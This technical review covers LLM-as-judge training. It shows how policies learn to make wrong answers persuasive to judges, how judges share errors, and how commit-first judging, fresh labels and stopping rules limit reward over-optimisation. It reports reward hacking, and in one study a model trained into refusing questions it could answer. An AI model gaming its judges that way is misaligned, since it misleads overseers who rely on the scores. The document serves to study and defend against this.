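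The pass rate can therefore overstate accuracy by at most ten points for a model that already answers 90% of a domain's questions correctly, but by as much as 70 points for one that starts at 30%. Cold starts often involve the second kind of model, and nobody has an answer key to reveal the problem. But if a specialist answers just 200 of the prompts and keeps the answers out of training, the team can estimate accuracy to within about six points and compare it with the pass rate after every round.

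The weakness can also arise naturally. Zhou also let a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason freely about programming problems and checked its programs against hidden tests. When the model chose its favourite from 16 attempts at each problem, the gap was 0.588, compared with 0.20 for a single attempt. The chosen programs passed the tests 29% of the time, and single attempts passed 27% of the time, so selection alone had the same effect as training.

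But a low starting accuracy doesn't make failure certain. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with online reinforcement learning, using the model's own estimate that its answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a real answer key. Here the policy could write out its working, which gave it a way to find more correct answers. Accuracy collapsed when training continued for much longer, but including the true answer in 1% of the judge's prompts largely prevented this.

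### Did the judge change, or the answers?

To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so DPO itself did not cause the inflation. The small rise also shows that the restricted policy had little accuracy to gain, even from perfect labels. The judge's verdicts therefore explain the inflated pass rate more than the flat accuracy.

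Training made the policy's wrong answers more convincing. Zhou used the untrained model to grade answers from before and after training, and on a sample of 128 questions it approved 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The policy and the judge shared one set of weights, so training might also have made the judge more lenient, but Zhou ruled this out as the main cause by using the same untrained model to grade both sets. Length bias doesn't explain the change either, because the approved wrong answers were shorter on average after training.

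Other judges were also more easily fooled after the policy's training. The table gives percentages for the mildest of the three runs. The last two columns show how much more often each judge approved correct answers than wrong ones. Zero would mean that its verdicts didn't help distinguish between them.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Lead for correct answers, before | Lead for correct answers, after |
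|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 31.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 36.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 37.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all approve | 43.8 | 55.2 | 31.1 | 8.6 |

Larger judges approved fewer wrong answers, but the 14-billion-parameter model still approved three quarters of them. Llama looks the strictest, partly because it also rejected about a third of the correct answers.

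The inflation appeared in only three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, where the judge initially approved only 13% of the policy's wrong answers.

### Judges that share a blind spot

The three judges, which came from different families, unanimously approved 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest run and 65% on average over three runs, so requiring unanimous approval would still let many wrong answers through.

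Part of the reason is that each judge approved so many wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have approved $0.906\times0.568\times0.918=47\%$ of them. The actual share was higher because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that half of all wrong answers look convincing, and that each of three judges approves 95% of the convincing ones and 5% of the others. Each judge then approves half of the wrong answers. All three approve 43% of them, nearly all convincing, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were independent. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers convincing, unanimous approval rises to 77%. The judges can't correct one another because they all respond to how convincing an answer looks, which is what training increases.

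Zhou expresses this with a shared plausibility signal $s$. If $q_i(s)$ is the chance that judge $i$ approves a wrong answer with plausibility $s$, and every $q_i$ rises or stays level as $s$ rises, then for three judges

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[q_2(s)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[q_3(s)\big]$$

The left side is the rate of unanimous approval, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges were independent. Majority votes have the same weakness, as does any other rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer. Training against the three judges together raised the share of wrong answers that all three approved from 41% to 73%, and raised approval by a fourth judge, not used in training, from 56% to 85%.

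Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two judges. If they accept false claims at rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$f_1f_2+\rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

For Zhou's Llama and Gemma judges after training, the first term is 52%, and a correlation of 0.3 adds only four percentage points. More accurate judges would therefore have helped much more than judges with less similar errors.

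Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with fixed true-or-false claims, using classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. They also propose checking for shared errors without labels by showing two judges both a claim and its opposite. If both judges accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

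Adding many judges brings little more independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. With $k$ judges and an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always.

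Judges can also do harm when they reject the same kind of correct answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to train models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges made the same mistake.

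An outside judge can still be better than self-judging. In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that strong models were more likely to approve wrong answers that came from themselves or a related model, and that judges from other families brought larger gains. Changing the family probably helped more than it did in Zhou's experiment because Lu's policies had not trained against the judges.

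### Committing to an answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before grading and to reject an answer when uncertain, but the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. The policy's answer was already in the prompt, and the judge's own calculation tended to reach the same result.

The remedy that worked required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing. The policy's answer stayed visible, but it passed only if it matched the judge's. Approval of wrong answers fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in a sample of 128 questions. Hiding the policy's answer altogether gave the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still approved 97% of correct answers.

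A judge that works independently approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If $s$ is now the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong, then

$$f\le 1-s$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. The figure under the earlier instruction was 71.9%, about ten times as high, so the policy's answer must have been influencing the judge.

The remedy also prevented the inflation when Zhou used it as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge approved none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, as expected for a policy that gained only three points when trained with the real answer key.

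Zhou attributes the improvement to committing first, but the remedy also replaced the judge's overall score with an exact comparison, so order alone may have a smaller effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge of code quality matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time when it wrote its reasons before its score, and 42.6% when it wrote the score first. The original arithmetic judge was also limited to 256 tokens and used a format that put the score first, so it had little room to check the working. A modern reasoning judge might do better without a special procedure.

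The remedy also had an advantage in the arithmetic experiment because the judge was far better at the task than the restricted policy. The judge's answers were right 93% of the time, so matching them was almost as good as matching an answer key. In a new domain, a policy's weakness is more likely to come from missing knowledge, which a judge built from the same model would also lack. In the programming test, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

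Stronger models have the same problem on tasks they can't solve. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to select programs over repeated rounds. On one task, 90 and 93 of 96 programs in two runs scored highly but failed hidden tests, and having the judge commit to its own program first reduced both counts to zero. On another task, the judge's own program was faulty, and committing first raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The study covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. But Gozel's advice to have a judge solve some problems with known answers before relying on it is easy to follow.

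A model's earlier answers can also serve as the commitment. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the answer key, without the large loss of former capitals.

### When there is no single right answer

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only when the task has a final answer that a program can match. Two good summaries of an article may have no sentence in common, so a judge that wrote its own summary and required a match would reject nearly everything. A looser comparison could still penalise good summaries for making different choices from the judge's.

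Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, show how this can happen with a reference written by a person. Their judge looked for factual errors in news summaries. When it had only the article, it flagged 31% of correct sentences as wrong. Adding a good reference summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge treated facts missing from the reference as errors. But a reference improved the judge's accuracy on questions with one correct answer.

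References can still help rank open-ended answers by overall quality. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that high-quality reference answers made judges more accurate on five benchmarks. A model that used these references to judge its own answers and was then trained with DPO did about as well as one trained with a separate reward model. But those references came from outside the loop, and a weak judge's own answer would be a worse reference.

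Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests before seeing any answers, but leaves this to future work. A rubric would stop the judge from changing its standards to suit a persuasive answer, but the policy could still learn to exploit its wording. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that policies can satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls. Wahi saw a similar problem in contract review, where an automatic prompt optimiser filled the explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

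Some open-ended answers contain parts that a judge can check exactly. For example, before reading a proposed treatment plan, the judge could write down its own diagnosis, drug and dose range, then compare them with the plan's. This would help only if its own answers were correct, and its verdict on the rest of the plan could still depend on how convincing the prose was.

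## Updating the judge between rounds

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those it learned to rank, so the scores it gives can keep rising after the answers' true quality has begun to fall. Retraining the judge between rounds might prevent this over-optimisation, but it requires a source of new training labels.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully (Gao is not the author of the noisy-label study). A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised GPT-3 policies against these, and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point. With distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

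$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain has disappeared at $e$ times that distance. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, for example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 55 and is back where it started at 403.

Random noise in a judge's scores makes the true gain smaller than the measured gain, but simple forms of noise would not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. Larger judges and more training labels both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance.

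DPO has a similar curve even without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models on fixed pairs of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 as the evaluator. Runs with a weak KL constraint performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation in this study, although it showed the clearest signs of it in the SPPO experiment.

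How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much the judge knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the judge learned from $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$, the true gain is at most

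$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit. A new domain should lower $p$ because fewer of the judge's comparisons are relevant. With 500,000 comparisons, the useful limit on $K$ is 13.1 if $p$ is one half but only 4.6 if $p$ is one in 10,000.

In their experiments, the best achievable gain grew very slowly as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. The predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the smallest judge's results almost perfectly, but so did $\log M$. They selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so the numerical limits above don't carry over to a training run. The direction probably does, and a generic judge in an unfamiliar field needs a tighter limit.

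### Fresh labels in every round

The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a new judge, the final gold score is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add.

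Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested updating the judge between rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter judges. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, this reward model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new judge on the labels. They then trained the policy against that judge for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every design with eight random seeds.

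In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar KL divergences, as long as the policy restarted from its original version each round.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, with the clearest advantage at KL divergences of 50 to 200. It gave the fourth judge 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds was only slightly better than using the latest labels alone, so pooling seems to help mainly by providing more data.

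Combining the judges themselves was less useful. Averaging the scores or the weights of old and new judges gave about the same result as using the newest judge. But with 160-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust choice, though it limits how far the policy can develop. When each round continued from the latest policy, early damage was hard to undo, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. SPPO and many iterative DPO recipes continue from the latest policy, so they may face a similar risk, although their rounds are usually much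 shorter.

Gains flattened after three rounds, without the proportional growth the formula predicts, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The formula assumes that distances add up, which is not true when the policy restarts, and neither of the designs that accumulated distance fully matched the results of restarting. The early improvement may also look unusually large because the first judge had only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than Gao and colleagues found necessary for a useful judge.

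This design uses 1,000 new labels in every round, which aren't available in a cold start. Doctors would need about 333 hours to make 4,000 medical comparisons if each one takes five minutes.

Judges can overstate progress even when human feedback is plentiful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a conversational model in production, where each new version was tested against the previous one. Reward models predicted win rates of 53.6–57.6%, but human evaluations gave 50.2–52.5%. Version 12 failed, which the paper attributes to overfitting the reward model.

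### Mutual-Taught: before-and-after pairs

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update the judge without new labels. They assume that a round of training improves the policy, so its answers after the round should be better than its answers before.

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The winner is the shortest answer with an above-average score, and the loser is the lowest-scoring answer.
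2. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps.
3. The judge compares each checkpoint with the previous policy on 2,000 fixed prompts. The checkpoint with the highest win rate becomes the new policy, but training stops if that rate is below 60%.
4. The old and new policies both answer another set of prompts. The new policy's answer automatically becomes the winner.
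5. The judge discards pairs in which it strongly prefers the old answer, by more than one standard deviation of its scores.
6. A fresh copy of the original judge trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with the original judge's own rankings from the first round. The next round uses this new judge.

Step 4 resembles SPIN, with the policy's newer answers in place of the demonstrations.

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

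| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.1 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| SPPO | 23.1 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| Mutual-Taught | 23.1 | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |

After two rounds, Mutual-Taught led iterative DPO by 10.7 points, even though it kept a third of the prompts for the judge. Not all of that lead comes from updating the judge, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first round, when both methods had used the same original judge. Choosing the best checkpoint may explain part of that early lead.

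A cleaner test used the judges to train a different policy, Mistral-7B, with one round of DPO. The win rate was 42.0% with the original judge, 45.5% with the judge after one update and 46.8% after two. The updated judges therefore seem better, at least on prompts like these.

The improvement was uneven. On RewardBench, two updates raised the judge's average accuracy from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Its score on difficult chat pairs rose only from 65.1% to 66.3%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already strong at reasoning, so its reasoning answers made better training data for the judge. If so, the judge will improve least in domains where the policy starts out weak, even though those are the domains where a better judge is most needed.

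### If a round makes the policy worse

Everything depends on the assumption that newer answers are better. In a longer experiment, Shi and colleagues split the policy's 40,000 prompts into four rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the previous policy, according to the judge (%) | 63.5 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 57.7 |
| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 34.7 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 40.3 |

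In the fourth round, the judge still rated the new policy higher, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 4.6 points. If the method had continued, it would have labelled the worse policy's answers as winners and trained the next judge on them. Step 5 offers little protection because it uses the same judge that had just rated the new policy higher.

The 60% rule would have stopped training in time, but the threshold was based on the first round's win rate and tested in a single run. A threshold of 55% would have allowed the fourth round.

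Even a successful round produces many wrong labels. If the new policy's answers are better on 65% of prompts, 35% of the labels are wrong before filtering. A judge can still learn from such data if the errors are random, but they may well be systematic. If a round made medical answers more polished but slightly less accurate, the before-and-after pairs would teach the judge to value polish over accuracy, and the next round would push the policy further that way. Shi and colleagues prove that their method keeps improving, but their proof assumes unbiased labels, so it doesn't cover this case.

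*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that policies and judges that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts. Another approach, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), is to feed the policy's internal activations to the judge during training. This may help the judge adapt as the policy changes, but the activations contain no outside evidence about whether the answers have improved.

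### A judge with several dimensions

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL; Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge frozen and changes how training uses its verdicts. The paper argues that a single score lets the policy exploit whichever feature affects that score most. The GPRL judge compares answers along three dimensions learned from preference data, which roughly contrast helpfulness with verbosity, factual accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness.

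In each dimension $l$, the judge gives answer $i$ two coordinates, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Its score against answer $j$ is

$$s_l(i,j)=b_i a_j-a_i b_j$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. Unlike a difference between two rewards, this score can represent circular preferences.

The policy generates eight answers to each prompt. For each dimension, GPRL averages each answer's scores against the other seven, then rescales the eight averages to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It adds up each answer's three rescaled scores and uses the total in a GRPO update. Rescaling prevents a dimension from dominating just because its raw scores vary more.

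A drift monitor also tracks the share $\alpha_l(t)$ of the raw scores' variance that comes from each dimension at training step $t$. It compares these shares with their starting values:

$$D(t)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l(t)\log\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}$$

If $D$ exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weights of dimensions whose share has grown, raises the weights of the others and strengthens the KL penalty. For example, if three equal shares become 70%, 15% and 15%, $D$ reaches 0.28. One correction then changes the weights from 1 each to about 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The weights and the penalty gradually return to normal after $D$ falls below the threshold.

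The policy was again Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 over five passes through the training prompts, in per cent.

| Judge | Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2B | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8B | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
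| 8B | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Both runs peaked in the second pass and then declined without the controller, but levelled off near their best scores with it. The extra dimensions mattered more than the controller at the third pass. With the 8B judge, one dimension gave 44.21%, two gave 51.86% and three gave 56.51%. Ordinary GRPO with a single-score judge trained on the same data reached 41.92%, and its answers were longer.

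The controller's benefit is harder to explain than Umer and colleagues suggest. With the 8B judge and no controller, $D$ was only 0.11 at the end of the third pass, well below the threshold of 0.2. Yet at that point the score was 3.67 points higher with the controller than without it. Even with the threshold raised to 0.4, the score was 2.78 points higher than with the controller off. Unless $D$ briefly rose much higher during training, the controller should not have intervened in these runs, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

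The monitor needs no labels, which makes it attractive for a cold start, but it can only detect an imbalance among the dimensions the judge already has. If none of them reflects whether a drug dose is correct, the doses can get worse without affecting $D$. Favouring one dimension may also be justified in a new domain. With a threshold of 0.05, the controller intervened so early that the score fell to 52.44%, slightly below the run without a controller.

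GPRL would be difficult to combine with Mutual-Taught. GPRL's monitor relies on the judge's scale staying the same throughout training, and Mutual-Taught's updates to the judge would change that scale.

### Stopping rules and other brakes

A KL limit is the simplest way to restrain the policy, as long as it covers the total distance from the original policy and doesn't reset every round. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. RSPO's results were more encouraging. You can't tell from the judge's score where quality peaks, so choosing the limit requires some other measure of quality.

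Three rounds is a reasonable maximum to plan for. Repeated SPPO training, Wolf and colleagues' experiments and the four-round Mutual-Taught run all stopped improving at about that point. But a round can be any size, and Rafailov and colleagues saw policies peak within a single pass through the data, so saving checkpoints within each round is worthwhile. The training loss is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, because in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relation to the win rate.

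Using new prompts in each round, as SPPO does, limits overfitting but doesn't correct a general bias such as a preference for long answers. When Shi and colleagues reused their prompts for a second full cycle, they restarted both models from their original versions and kept only the improved training data. Both models continued to improve.

A held-out judge, not used in training, can reveal some of the damage. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the policy independently and looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak support from other checks. If the training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's falls, that is a good reason to stop training. Agreement between the two is less reassuring, because judges from other model families also became easier to fool in Zhou's hidden-key audit.

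Human checks are the best protection against errors that judges share, and they need far fewer labels if the team uses them only to decide when to stop. Two hundred comparisons between the new policy and the best earlier one would be far too few to train a judge, but they give a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the win rate. That is enough to detect a serious decline, such as a win rate of 40%, but not a slight one. Checking four rounds would take 800 comparisons, a fifth of the number in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

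The checks should use prompts that never appear in training, and the raters shouldn't know which policy wrote which answer. Comparing many checkpoints on the same 200 prompts would favour checkpoints that did well on those prompts by chance, so the final test needs a separate set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adding safety tests and deliberately difficult prompts to the final human evaluation. In Mutual-Taught, the best time for a human check is between steps 3 and 4, before the judge learns to prefer the new policy's answers.
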